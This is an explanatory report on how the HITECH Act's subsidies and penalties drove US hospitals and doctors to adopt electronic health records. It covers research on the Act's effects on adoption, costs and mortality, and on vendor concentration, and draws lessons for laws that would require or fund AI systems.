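# What mandated health record adoption teaches about legally requiring AI systems

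## What is a health record mandate, and what would an AI mandate be?

An electronic health record (EHR) is software in which clinicians record, order and look up a patient's care. In 2008 most American hospitals still relied on paper for much of this work. The next year Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs and later cut payments to those that had not. By 2021 EHR use had risen by 87 percentage points among hospitals and by 61 among physicians, according to *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*. Over the same years the software market became more concentrated, hospitals found it hard to leave their vendors, and clinicians complained of unsafe designs and long hours of data entry.

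Legislators face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). Some American states have funded AI systems that look for guns in schools, and others have considered requiring weapons detection. EHR adoption is a natural precedent because of its scale. *The HITECH Era in Retrospect* (Halamka and Tripathi, 2017) says that no other part of the American economy of similar size and complexity had computerised so fast.

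### What an EHR does

The federal health IT office, ONC (the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology), describes an electronic health record (EHR) in *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* as "a digital version of a patient's paper chart". On a hospital ward, a nurse enters the patient's blood pressure, weight and allergies. The doctor opens the same record, reads the history, scans and laboratory results, and writes a note. Unlike a scanned chart, an EHR can also check prescriptions. If the doctor prescribes a drug on screen, the software can compare it with the patient's other medicines and allergies and warn of any conflict. The order goes to the pharmacy, new test results are added to the record, and the billing office uses the record to charge the insurer.

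Paper health records suffered from illegible handwriting, misplaced charts, and information lost when one team handed a patient to the next, according to *The development and impact of adopting electronic health records*. Batt and Appelbaum (2025), in *Financialization through Health IT, Part I*, recount that by the 1990s many hospitals used computers for billing and scheduling but paper for most clinical work. They also describe the report that did most to make reliance on paper look dangerous. In 2000, the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year and recommended EHRs as part of the remedy.

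Adoption still stayed low. Harvard School of Public Health's *Study finds U.S. hospitals extremely slow to adopt electronic health records* (2009) reports that 1.5% of the 2,952 hospitals that answered a 2008 survey had a comprehensive EHR, meaning 24 functions in every major clinical unit. Another 7.6% had a basic one, meaning ten functions in at least one unit. Adoption was only a little higher in doctors' offices, where 4% of physicians had a comprehensive system and 13% a basic one, according to CBS News. Three quarters of hospitals already had electronic laboratory and radiology systems, as Fierce Healthcare's *Very few hospitals boast comprehensive EHR systems* noted. But they lacked software that connected these systems and included clinicians' own work.

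Money was the main obstacle to adoption. A hospital's EHR system could cost between $20 million and $200 million, and 73% of the hospitals without one cited a lack of capital. But 36% cited resistance from physicians and 32% cited an unclear return on the investment, and a subsidy does less to address those problems.

### What the HITECH Act did, and why people call it a mandate

The HITECH Act set a goal of an EHR for each person in the United States by 2014, within a national system for exchanging health information. Congress expected the system to improve care, reduce errors and lower costs, and also to bring "greater competition" and "increased consumer choice" (U.S. Code, *Health Information Technology and Quality*, 2015). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) made the payments through Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the federal and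 state insurance for people on low incomes. ONC ran certification, the testing of the products. To be paid, a provider had to use a certified EHR for a list of tasks that the law called "meaningful use". The programme had an early budget of about $19 billion, but by September 2018 it had paid $38.4 billion to some 547,000 clinicians and hospitals, according to CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program* (2018). Medicaid payments were to continue until 2021, according to Health IT Answers.

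No provision of the Act ordered a private hospital or doctor to buy an EHR. Congress included a section, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary application and use of adopted standards and implementation specifications* (2014), to rule out reading the Act as a general duty on private entities to adopt its technical standards. Instead, according to its guidance to providers, CMS reduced Medicare payments to those who were not meaningful users, starting in October 2014 for hospitals and January 2015 for doctors. A doctor could lawfully keep paper charts and accept the lower payments, and a doctor who billed only Medicaid faced no reduction.

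Batt and Appelbaum nevertheless call this a mandate, by which they mean "the combination of subsidies until 2015 and financial penalties after that". Their usage is reasonable, because a hospital can turn down a bonus but few hospitals can do without Medicare patients, and managers find it harder to ignore a cut in income they already count on than a grant they never applied for. The American Academy of Family Physicians captured the ambiguity before the first payments, when it told doctors that the programmes were voluntary but that everyone should look closely at the incentives and penalties. CMS also used the word "mandated", but only for the payment cuts, which it said Congress had mandated.

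The wording matters for the argument about blame. If providers had no choice, the law is responsible for every purchase they made. If they had a choice, even a costly one, they and their vendors were each responsible for some of what followed.

### How hard a law can push

An AI mandate, in the same loose sense, would be any law that makes people use an AI system by order, payment, penalty or condition of funding. These methods differ greatly in force, and the list below goes from the weakest to the strongest, at least on paper.

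1. Funding. The government pays those who adopt and leaves everyone else alone. The Medicaid half of HITECH worked this way: in their first year clinicians could collect simply for adopting, installing or upgrading a certified EHR, according to CMS's *EHR Incentive Programs*, and those who declined lost nothing.
2. Liability protection. The law softens the legal consequences for people who follow an approved practice. A section that Congress added to HITECH in January 2021, now in the U.S. Code, did this for data security: a hospital that can show it followed "recognized security practices", which the Code ties to published cybersecurity standards, may face a smaller fine after a breach.
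3. Condition of payment. The government attaches the technology to money that it pays for something else. HITECH told federal agencies to write health IT standards into their contracts with providers, under a section that the U.S. Code's *Application to private entities* (2015) sets out.
4. Penalty. Those who do not adopt lose money they would otherwise have received, as with the Medicare cuts.
5. Direct order. Minnesota passed a law in 2007 under which all hospitals and health care providers "must have in place" an interoperable EHR by January 2015, in the words of Minnesota Statutes' *Electronic Health Record Technology* (2013). For AI the nearest equivalents are bills that would require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. Lawmakers in at least three states were considering them in March 2026, Education Week (2026) reported, although Georgia's version would also accept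 an ordinary metal detector.
6. Naming a product. The law leaves buyers a single supplier. In 2024 Kansas legislators passed criteria for AI gun detection that only one company, ZeroEyes, met, according to the Star Tribune.

The order of this list is only a rough guide to how much pressure a law exerts in practice. MedCity News' *Minnesota excludes solo docs, cash practices from EHR mandate* (2015) reported that the state had exempted doctors who practised alone, and that its mandate carried no penalty for noncompliance. Providers there therefore had more reason to worry about the "voluntary" federal programme, although a state mandate sounds much stronger than a Medicare cut. Minnesota abolished the requirement in June 2019, according to Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota Interoperable Electronic Health Record Requirements*.

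Naming a product also differs in kind from the other five. It concerns how narrow the choice is, and a law can narrow the choice without putting much pressure on anyone. The Kansas plan, for example, offered schools money but did not require any of them to buy. Legislators did not need to name the company, because it was enough to require, among other things, that the supplier already have its product in at least 30 states (Fortune, 2024). Governor Laura Kelly vetoed that version, then allowed $10 million in 2025 once the plan included competitive bidding, according to The Beacon's *Lawmakers OK funding to use AI to spot guns in Kansas schools* (2025). When the state opened applications in January 2026, the product was still the one from ZeroEyes (Salina Post, 2026).

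HITECH belongs at the other end of that scale. It favoured a class of product, the certified EHR, and each hospital chose which vendor's certified EHR to use. This makes the market's later concentration harder to explain, because no official chose which vendors would dominate.

### Requiring a tool or requiring a result

A technology requirement makes people use a specific product or type of product, while a performance standard sets a result and leaves the means open. For example, to reduce medication errors, a legislature could require hospitals to order drugs through a computer, or it could set a limit on serious errors and let each hospital decide whether to buy software, hire pharmacists or do both.

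Blumenthal and Tavenner, then senior officials at ONC and CMS, wrote in *The “Meaningful Use” Regulation for Electronic Health Records* (2010) that HITECH's goal was use that achieved "significant improvements in care". But the measures in the first rule were mostly counts of use. More than 80% of patients had to have at least one entry in a list of current diagnoses, and doctors had to send more than 40% of eligible prescriptions electronically. The core requirement for exchanging information between providers was at least one test.

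Halamka and Tripathi describe the result of a later requirement of this kind. To encourage data sharing, the programme had providers adopt secure e-mail and count the messages they sent. Many organisations set up what the two call "dead letter boxes" and met the target by sending messages there, with no assurance that any patient benefited. This is a strong example because compliance rose while data sharing, the requirement's own goal, may not have improved.

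There is still a reasonable case for requiring the tool. An auditor can easily count prescriptions, but error rates are much harder to assess. A hospital that looks carefully for its errors will report more of them, and one with sicker patients may do worse through no fault of its own. Some benefits also depend on other people having the tool. A hospital cannot send records electronically to a clinic that only keeps paper records, however well it performs itself.

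The same choice arises with AI. A legislature worried about doctors' paperwork could require or subsidise ambient scribes, AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Or it could limit the hours doctors spend on notes after work, without specifying the software.

### Certification, interoperability and lock-in

A law that rewards a class of product has to define that class, and HITECH did so through certification. A certified EHR had to hold a patient's demographic and clinical information and be able to support clinical decisions and physicians' orders, capture and search information about quality, and exchange data with other sources. Federal law describes certification as voluntary, but if a vendor skipped it, its customers could not claim the payments. The definition covers what a product can do, but not its usability, which is how easily and safely a tired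 doctor can use it.

Interoperability is the ability of different systems to exchange data and use what they receive. Using the data is more demanding than exchanging it. If a clinic sends a hospital a picture of a medication list, the hospital's doctors can read it. If the clinic sends the list as structured data, the hospital's software can also check the next prescription against it. Batt and Appelbaum note that HITECH called for interoperable systems but set no sanctions for adopting systems that weren't interoperable.

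Lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a vendor because the switching costs exceed the gain from a better product. For a hospital, these costs include new licences, transferring old records, retraining staff, and lost patient visits while staff learn the new system. If a rival product would be worth $20 million to a hospital over its lifetime but moving to it would cost $50 million, the hospital is sensible to stay, and its present vendor has little reason to fear losing it. Lock-in can happen without a law, but a law with a deadline can lock in thousands of buyers at about the same time, before they have had much chance to compare products.

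### Compulsion, design, or neither

People who agree about what went wrong after 2009 disagree about the cause. Batt and Appelbaum put much of the blame on compulsion. They argue that the subsidies and penalties set off a "rush to adopt" that favoured the established vendors, whose systems were not ready to share data. Halamka and Tripathi credit HITECH with an "invaluable" part in spreading EHRs, but they blame how officials designed the requirements. They say there were too many rules about process, and that certification work took up time vendors' programmers might have spent on what users wanted. Blumenthal and Tavenner, who were promoting the programme when they wrote, called widespread use of EHRs "inevitable", which suggests a third explanation. If they were right, some of the harm would have come without the law, which mainly brought it forward.

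Each answer has a different consequence for AI. If compulsion caused the harms, legislators should be slow to require AI systems. If the law's design caused them, legislators could still require AI systems but write the law better. If the harms would have come anyway, they will also reach hospitals and schools that buy AI voluntarily, so declining to legislate won't prevent them. The answer may well differ between harms, since lock-in might have one cause and hours of data entry another. All of this depends on how much HITECH changed adoption, because a law that barely affected how many hospitals bought an EHR could hardly have caused much of what followed.

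## Did the incentive programme raise adoption and improve care?

HITECH led hospitals to adopt EHRs sooner than they otherwise would have, although researchers disagree about how much sooner. It is less clear that patients received better or cheaper care as a result. Several of the main studies on this examined hospitals that bought their systems by choice, before the programme made any payments.

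### What a doctor could gain or lose

The Medicare programme covered doctors of medicine and osteopathy, dentists, podiatrists, optometrists and chiropractors, according to CMS's *2018 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2017). Those who also qualified for Medicaid had to choose one programme. Medicaid paid up to $63,750 over six years and let doctors skip years, while Medicare paid up to $44,000 over five consecutive years, with the most going to those who started early. The table compares three doctors, using the payment schedule in *Medicare and Medicaid EHR Incentive Program Basics* and the penalties CMS later applied.

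| Year | Joined in 2011 | Joined in 2014 | Never joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | $18,000 | | |
| 2012 | $12,000 | | |
| 2013 | $8,000 | | |
| 2014 | $4,000 | $12,000 | |
| 2015 | $2,000 | $8,000 | 1% cut |
| 2016 | | $4,000 | 2% cut |
| 2017 | | | 3% cut |
| 2018 | | | 3% cut |
| Total | $44,000 | $24,000 | $9,000 lost on billings of $100,000 a year |

A doctor who waited until 2015 to join received no bonus. CMS later reported the maximum bonus as $43,720 instead of $44,000. The $280 difference is 2% of the last three payments to a doctor who joined in 2011, which fits the automatic 2% cut in Medicare payments that began in April 2013.

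For a doctor with $100,000 of Medicare billings a year, the bonus was worth almost five times as much as avoiding the penalty. CMS had warned that the penalty could reach 5%, but Congress moved doctors into a broader system of performance pay, and the HITECH penalties stopped after 2018. Some doctors also avoided them through hardship exceptions, for example if their area lacked adequate internet access.

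About 180,000 clinicians still faced a payment cut in 2018, the penalty's fourth year, while more than 400,000 had received at least one incentive payment since 2011. Some of the 180,000 may have had an EHR but failed to meet the other requirements. Even so, the number still facing a cut shows that the penalty was not enough to make all doctors comply.

### What a hospital could gain or lose

Hospitals had more money at stake. Medicare's programme was for acute care hospitals, so it left out psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, among others. CMS's *EHR Incentive Program for Medicare Hospitals* (2013) gives the formula for each year's payment:

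**Payment = initial amount × Medicare share × transition factor**

The initial amount was $2 million plus $200 for each patient discharged, from the 1,150th discharge of the year to the 23,000th. The Medicare share was roughly the proportion of bed-days that Medicare patients used, adjusted upward for hospitals that gave free care to the poor. The transition factor reduced the payment each year, falling from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

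One of CMS's examples is a hospital with 12,000 discharges and a Medicare share of 0.9. Its initial amount was $4,170,200, so a full-rate payment would have been about $3.75 million. If it first qualified in 2011 and its patient numbers stayed the same, it would have collected about $9.4 million over four years. If it first qualified in 2014, it would have started at a factor of 0.75 and collected about $5.6 million over three years.

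Neither sum would have covered even the cheapest hospital system described earlier, which cost $20 million, although a hospital could also claim from Medicaid. Medicare paid only after a hospital had met the requirements, so the hospital had to find the money for the system first. The formula therefore gave managers a strong reason to hurry but helped less where hospitals could not raise that money.

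The hospital penalty reduced the annual increase in Medicare's rates but did not cut the existing rate. Starting in October 2014, a hospital that was not a meaningful user lost 25% of the increase, rising to 50% a year later and 75% after that, according to CMS's *2016 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet*. If rates were due to rise by 2% each year, the hospital would have received an increase of 1.5% in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.5% after that.

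### What providers had to do for the money

CMS planned to raise its demands in three stages. Stage 1, which began in 2011, mainly required doctors and hospitals to record information in a standard form. CMS (2010) set 25 objectives for doctors, who had to meet 15 core ones and at least five of the other ten. Hospitals had 24, including 14 core ones. National Academies Press' *Summary Overview of Meaningful Use Objectives* shows that many thresholds were low, which was reasonable for practices that had used paper the year before. More than 30% of patients taking any medicine had to have at least one drug order entered by computer. A practice also had to set up one decision support rule, such as a reminder that a diabetic patient is due a blood test.

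Stage 2 required more exchange of information and more involvement by patients. Hospitals had to meet 16 core objectives and three of six others, while doctors had to meet 17 core objectives and three of six others. CMS delayed the start by a year to October 2013 after hospitals asked for an orderly transition, the American Hospital Association told its members. CMS had proposed that 10% of a provider's patients should look up their information online, but the final rule required only 5%, according to Health Data Management's *First Look at the Final Stage 2 Meaningful Use Rules*. Providers had limited control over this measure because they couldn't make patients log in.

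Stage 3 was meant to improve outcomes, and the original timetable in *How to Attain Meaningful Use* scheduled it for 2016. CMS (2015) then made the stage optional in 2017 and compulsory from 2018. By then Medicare had stopped paying bonuses, so most of the money had rewarded recording and exchanging data. The final version of Stage 3 also relied heavily on higher thresholds and more data exchange, which still measure use rather than outcomes.

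To claim a payment, a provider entered its figures on a CMS website and attested, or formally declared, that it had met the objectives. In the first year, the figures had to cover only 90 consecutive days. CMS checked few of the supporting documents. The federal health department's inspector general estimated in *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* that $729.4 million, or 12% of the total paid to doctors and other eligible professionals, went to people who had not met the requirements. The estimate was based on sampled professionals who could not document their claims. Some of them may have used their EHRs as they said, but the official counts of meaningful users relied heavily on what providers reported about themselves.

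### How much of the adoption did the law cause?

Some hospitals would have bought EHRs without HITECH, so the law did not cause all of the large rise in EHR use after 2008. To estimate its effect, researchers have to work out what would have happened without it.

Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard did this in 2017 by using the hospitals that the law had left out. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that they compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that a policy doesn't affect from the change in a group that it does. If software became cheaper for everyone, for example, adoption would rise in both groups and the subtraction would remove that part of the rise.

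The share of eligible hospitals with an EHR grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards, so annual growth rose by 11 points. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose by 3.2 points, from 0.1 to 3.3. Adler-Milstein attributed the difference between these increases, 7.8 points a year, to HITECH. Over the five years from 2011 to 2015, that adds up to about 39 of the roughly 71 points by which adoption grew among eligible hospitals, so by this estimate the law caused slightly more than half of the growth.

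The calculation assumes that, without HITECH, adoption would have accelerated equally in both groups. That may be wrong, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then much faster. The eligible hospitals had already started adopting while the others had barely begun, so the eligible group might have accelerated more even without the law. The study would then overstate the law's effect. It could also understate the effect, because Congress passed the law in 2009, and hospitals that bought systems in 2009 or 2010 to be ready for the payments would count as part of the "before" period.

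*Investment subsidies and the adoption of electronic medical records in hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2015) found a smaller effect. Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. The paper estimated that without the incentives it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013. By this estimate, HITECH brought the 2011 level of adoption forward by about two years.

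They also estimated that each additional adoption cost $48 million. The figure is high because the government paid every hospital that qualified, including the many that would have bought an EHR without help. Adler-Milstein and Jha's results imply a much lower cost. If HITECH raised adoption by 39 percentage points among 4,268 hospitals, roughly 1,660 more hospitals adopted an EHR, and the $21 billion paid to hospitals comes to about $13 million per additional adoption.

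Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies counted different kinds of systems and ended in different years. The Harvard survey described earlier found that only about 9% of hospitals had even a basic EHR in 2008, so the 48% in the study by Dranove and colleagues must include much less complete systems. Their comparison also ends in 2011, the first year of payments. HITECH could have had a modest effect on whether hospitals owned some clinical software, but a larger effect on whether they completed their systems over the next four years.

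Both estimates imply that many hospitals would have bought an EHR within a few years anyway, so it is hard to blame HITECH for everything they came to dislike about EHRs. The law is more plausibly responsible for harms that came from so many hospitals buying at once. Neither study covers doctors' offices, where adoption rose less and there is less evidence here about why it rose.

### Which providers fell behind

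Adoption varied widely between hospitals, which the national averages don't show. *Pre-pandemic assessment* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that 84% of hospitals with at least 400 beds had a comprehensive EHR in 2019, compared with 50% of those with fewer than 100. The figure was 43% for for-profit hospitals and 78% for nonprofit ones. Adler-Milstein had said that HITECH "really moved the needle" on for-profit hospitals, which can be consistent with the 2019 gap if their adoption was very low to begin with.

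Rural hospitals, which are usually small, took longest to obtain comprehensive electronic health records (EHRs). *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* (Anzalone, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed hospital surveys from 2008 to 2023, to which about half of hospitals responded each year. The gap in adoption between urban and rural hospitals was small at first, when hardly any hospitals had a comprehensive EHR, but it grew to 25 percentage points in 2016, five years after the payments began.

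By 2023 nearly every urban and rural hospital had a certified EHR, but rural hospitals still used theirs for fewer tasks. For example, 71% of urban hospitals sent reports of certain diseases to health authorities directly from the EHR, compared with 46% of rural ones. Anzalone and colleagues point to rural hospitals' thinner profit margins, more limited access to capital and smaller technical teams. Payments for having a certified product could do little about the size of those teams.

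*Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption* reports that HITECH created 62 Regional Extension Centers with $657 million in federal funding. That funding was less than 2% of what the incentive programme had paid out by 2018. The centres helped practices choose a vendor, train their staff, secure patients' data and work through the meaningful use requirements. They were aimed at small practices and at rural and poorer areas, where a doctor might have no technical staff.

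By 2014, 89% of the practices and other providers that worked with a centre had adopted all or part of an EHR, compared with 58% of those that did not. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats these figures as proof that payments alone were not enough, but the comparison is too weak to prove that. A practice that asks for help with an EHR has usually already decided that it wants one, so part of the 31-point gap probably existed before the centres did anything. Still, the centres' services addressed problems that a later payment could not, such as how to compare vendors or reorganise an office.

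### The savings that RAND forecast

Adoption was a means to the benefits politicians had promised. In January 2009 President-elect Barack Obama said that computerised records would cut waste, reduce repeated tests and "save lives by reducing the deadly but preventable medical errors", as the Cato Institute quotes him.

The best-known forecast of savings came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (2005), Hillestad and colleagues estimated that EHRs could eventually save more than $81 billion a year through greater efficiency and safety, and that better prevention and management of chronic disease might double the savings. The forecast assumed that nearly all providers would adopt EHRs, connect them to one another and use them effectively.

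In 2013, two RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones, revisited the forecast in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*. They found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety, while annual American health spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast. An ageing population and new treatments also raise spending, so its growth alone is not a fair test. Kellermann and Jones blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and providers' failure to reorganise their work around the software.

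HITECH addressed slow adoption much better than it addressed the other causes. If Kellermann and Jones were right, higher adoption alone could not produce the savings.

*The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) supports the point about reorganising work. It examined operating costs at thousands of hospitals between 1996 and 2009 and found that, on average, costs rose slightly after a hospital adopted electronic records. In places with plenty of skilled IT workers, costs fell after about three years, but hospitals elsewhere still had higher costs after six. This is a problem for a national programme because it suggests that the rural hospitals that most needed encouragement to adopt were also the least likely to save money afterwards.

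*The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (Agha, 2014) examined 2.5 million Medicare admissions to 3,900 hospitals from 1998 to 2005, comparing the same hospitals before and after they adopted health IT. Billed charges rose by 1.3%, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the study found no savings even five years after adoption.

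More recent research has still not found the expected savings. In their 2025 review, published by the think tank CEPR, Batt and Appelbaum conclude that EHRs improved billing and communication within hospitals but did not necessarily reduce costs. They add that few studies count the full cost of installing and upgrading systems and retraining staff. The review is openly critical of the companies that profit from health IT, but its point about costs also applies to favourable studies. Better billing can also explain why hospitals value software that saves the country no money, since a hospital that documents more of what it did can collect more from insurers.

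### Did fewer patients die?

The most encouraging early evidence is on newborn deaths. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?*, followed American counties over 12 years and found that a 10% increase in births at hospitals with electronic records reduced these deaths by 16 per 100,000 live births. Most of the reduction came from conditions that need careful monitoring, where quick access to a patient's history is most likely to help.

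Hospitals with electronic records might have been better hospitals to begin with, so Miller and Tucker used differences between states' medical privacy laws. Strict privacy laws made electronic records less attractive to hospitals but had no obvious direct effect on whether babies survived. Looking only at differences in adoption that stemmed from these laws, Miller and Tucker still found a large fall in infant deaths. They put the cost at about $531,000 per life saved, far below the several million dollars that American agencies usually assign to preventing a death.

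Agha found no such benefit among Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. Adoption had little effect on deaths, readmissions or harmful drug reactions. Both findings can be true, because a system that helps staff monitor a fragile newborn may do little for an elderly patient with heart failure. But Medicare financed much of HITECH, and Agha's patients are more like the people whose care Medicare was paying for than newborns are.

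Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) suggest that the results may be mixed because hospitals need time to learn to use an EHR. Their study, *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature*, covers 2008 to 2013. It compares the number of functions in each hospital's EHR, such as ordering drugs by computer, with the share of patients who died within thirty days.

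Hospitals' death rates were 0.11 percentage points higher for each function they had at the start. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions, so the initial disadvantage disappeared in a little over a year. For each function added during the study, the death rate fell by 0.21 points a year. Small and non-teaching hospitals, which had lagged, gained most.

These figures are probably too large to be the effect of software alone. By the study's estimates, a hospital that added five functions would cut its death rate by about one percentage point every year. Hospitals that extended their EHRs may also have been hiring nurses or improving care in other ways, and the study could not fully separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the software. The pattern over time is more believable than the exact numbers, since a new system disrupts a ward before it helps.

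None of these studies measures how HITECH itself affected patients. Miller and Tucker, like Agha, used data from before the law, when hospitals adopted because they expected to benefit. Lin and colleagues covered the HITECH years but compared hospitals by their software, whether or not the subsidy had prompted them to buy it. A hospital that buys mainly to meet a deadline may well do worse than one that buys when it is ready.

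The evidence that people used the new tools is firmer. The share of prescribers who could send prescriptions electronically rose from 7% in 2008 to 92% in 2021, according to *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*. By 2022, 57% of Americans had looked at their medical records online, up from about a quarter in 2014. Many patients value these conveniences whether or not they help them live longer. A full account would also have to weigh these benefits against the hours clinicians spent entering data.

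### Is HITECH a model for other technologies?

Adler-Milstein and Jha's paper says the HITECH Act "could serve as a model" for speeding the adoption of other valuable technologies, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*. In the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein argued for wider use of such incentives where markets fail.

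The programme addressed a market failure. A hospital that buys an EHR bears the whole cost, but others share the benefit, such as the insurer that no longer pays for a repeated scan or the clinic that receives a complete history. Hospitals will therefore buy too few EHRs, even if the software is worth its price to the country as a whole. A subsidy is the standard remedy, and this one worked quickly across thousands of organisations that the government did not run.

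But this argument holds only if the product is valuable. An incentive can spread a poor product as efficiently as a good one, and in 2009 the evidence on EHRs was still thin. In *Should Government Subsidize Electronic Health Records?*, Marlow judged the programme by innovation and efficiency instead of adoption and concluded that it had largely failed. Fierce Healthcare's *Researchers HITECH Act was a driving force behind EHR adoption* reports that when Jha announced the 2017 results, he wrote that "the hard part" would be using EHRs to improve care.

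Adler-Milstein said at the time that the money might not yet feel well spent but would a decade later. Almost a decade later, the savings have still not appeared, but the delayed fall in deaths that she found with Lin and Jha gives some support to her optimism. On the evidence so far, HITECH is a good model for getting a technology into use quickly, but a legislature that copies it needs separate reasons to believe the technology is worth having.

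## Why did so few vendors end up with most hospitals?

HITECH let each hospital choose among the certified products, but most hospitals now use one of three vendors. Hospitals with more than half of all beds use Epic Systems, a private company that Judy Faulkner founded in Wisconsin in the 1970s. Its main rivals are Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and renamed Oracle Health, and Meditech, whose customers tend to be smaller hospitals. The law probably helped large vendors at the expense of small ones. It is a much less likely cause of Epic's lead over its large rivals, because that lead grew mostly after the rush to adopt.

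### From several vendors to one leader

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding the squares of vendors' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Holmgren and Apathy's *Trends in US hospital electronic health record vendor market concentration, 2012–2021* (2023) found that the index for hospital EHRs rose from 1,452 in 2012 to above 2,500 by 2018, according to Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues' *A problem of Epic proportion* (2026). Seven vendors of equal size would score roughly the 2012 figure, and four would score 2,500. American competition authorities then called a market "highly concentrated" above 2,500. They now use 1,800, according to the American Medical Association's *Competition in hospital markets* (2026).

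In the same study, Epic's share of hospital beds rose from 20.6% to 46.5%. Abulibdeh and colleagues date the higher figure to 2018, but it may belong to 2021, the study's last year. Blauer and Warburton's *US Hospital Market Share 2022* (2022), a report from KLAS Research, which tracks hospitals' software purchases, also puts Epic at nearly half of beds in 2021.

In the mid-2010s, Epic was one of three leading vendors with similar shares. Among the 2,362 hospitals in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*, 24.8% used Epic, 24.3% Meditech and 23.1% Cerner. By 2020 Epic had 31% of hospitals and Cerner 25%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic gains more ground in hospital EHR market share*. KLAS data reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* show that at the end of 2025 Epic had 43.7% of hospitals and 56.9%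 of beds. Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, had fallen to 21.9% of hospitals, and Meditech had 14.7%. Epic gained 77 hospitals that year and lost one.

These shares are estimates. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* acknowledges that KLAS may have missed some Oracle Health contracts, particularly at small hospitals, because the company declined to provide a list of its new contracts for 2024 or 2025. KLAS also credits a hospital to its new vendor when the contract is signed, although staff may go on using the old system for a year or more, so the shares partly reflect systems that clinicians are not yet using.

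### Working out the index by hand

The table uses KLAS's estimates for the end of 2024, from Pennic (2025), in *KLAS*.

| Vendor | Share of beds | Squared | Share of hospitals | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic | 54.9% | 3,014 | 42.3% | 1,789 |
| Oracle Health | 22.1% | 488 | 22.9% | 524 |
| Meditech | 12.7% | 161 | 14.8% | 219 |
| Altera | 3.0% | 9 | 3.0% | 9 |
| TruBridge | 2.4% | 6 | 7.6% | 58 |
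| Medhost | 1.2% | 1 | 2.3% | 5 |
| HHI | | about 3,680 | | about 2,605 |

The table leaves out the smallest vendors, but including them would barely change the bed-based figure. Even if a single company held all of the remaining beds, about 4% of the total, it would add only about 15 points. Epic alone accounts for more than four fifths of the figure, because squaring the shares gives so much weight to the largest one.

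Counting hospitals instead of beds gives a lower concentration figure because a rural hospital with 20 beds counts as much as a city hospital with 900. Epic's hospitals are about 30% larger than average, while TruBridge's are about a third of the average size. Beds better measure how many patients and clinicians depend on a vendor. But the market is highly concentrated by either measure, and the hospital-based figure rose again in 2025, to about 2,670.

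Local markets are often more concentrated than the national one. *The relationship between hospital and ehr vendor market dynamics* calculated the index for local markets, also by beds, and found that it exceeded 5,920 in a third of them. A market where one vendor had 72% of the beds and another had the rest would score just above that. This suggests that hospitals tend to choose what others nearby have chosen, or that the same owner chose for several of them. It does not mean that they have fewer sellers to choose from, because they can still buy from any national vendor.

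### How the law could have favoured large vendors

HITECH's payments rewarded speed, because hospitals that qualified late collected less. A small vendor with an excellent product might have had enough staff to install it in only five hospitals a year, while hundreds wanted a system at once. Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol (2019) report in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* that vendors also had little time to meet the certification criteria, and that the larger ones met them sooner. By 2017, they report, the top three vendors had 66% of the acute care hospital market. Batt and Appelbaum add that no federal subsidies emerged for innovative start-ups that might have challenged the established companies.

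Managers also had reason to choose cautiously. A hospital buying in 2011 needed a vendor that would finish the installation on time and still have a certified product several years later. Kaiser Permanente, a health system with 8.4 million patients, had chosen Epic in 2003 for a $1.8 billion project. Few people would have blamed a manager for choosing the same system, but one who chose a little-known vendor and missed an incentive payment would have had to explain the decision to the board. This caution was sensible for each hospital, but when thousands of managers face the same deadline, it favours the same few companies.

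Certification itself may have hurt small vendors, because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose it costs $1 million to prepare a product and take it through the tests. A vendor with 500 hospitals can recover that by charging each one $2,000, but a vendor with ten must charge $100,000. Vendors also have to pay again when the government changes the criteria, as it did between the stages of meaningful use. *Unintended Consequences of Data Sharing Under the Meaningful Use Program* argues that this expense encouraged consolidation and kept some innovative products off the market. The expense also led many companies committed to open-source software to stop giving away their code. The argument is plausible, but a count of the vendors that left the market for this reason would strengthen it.

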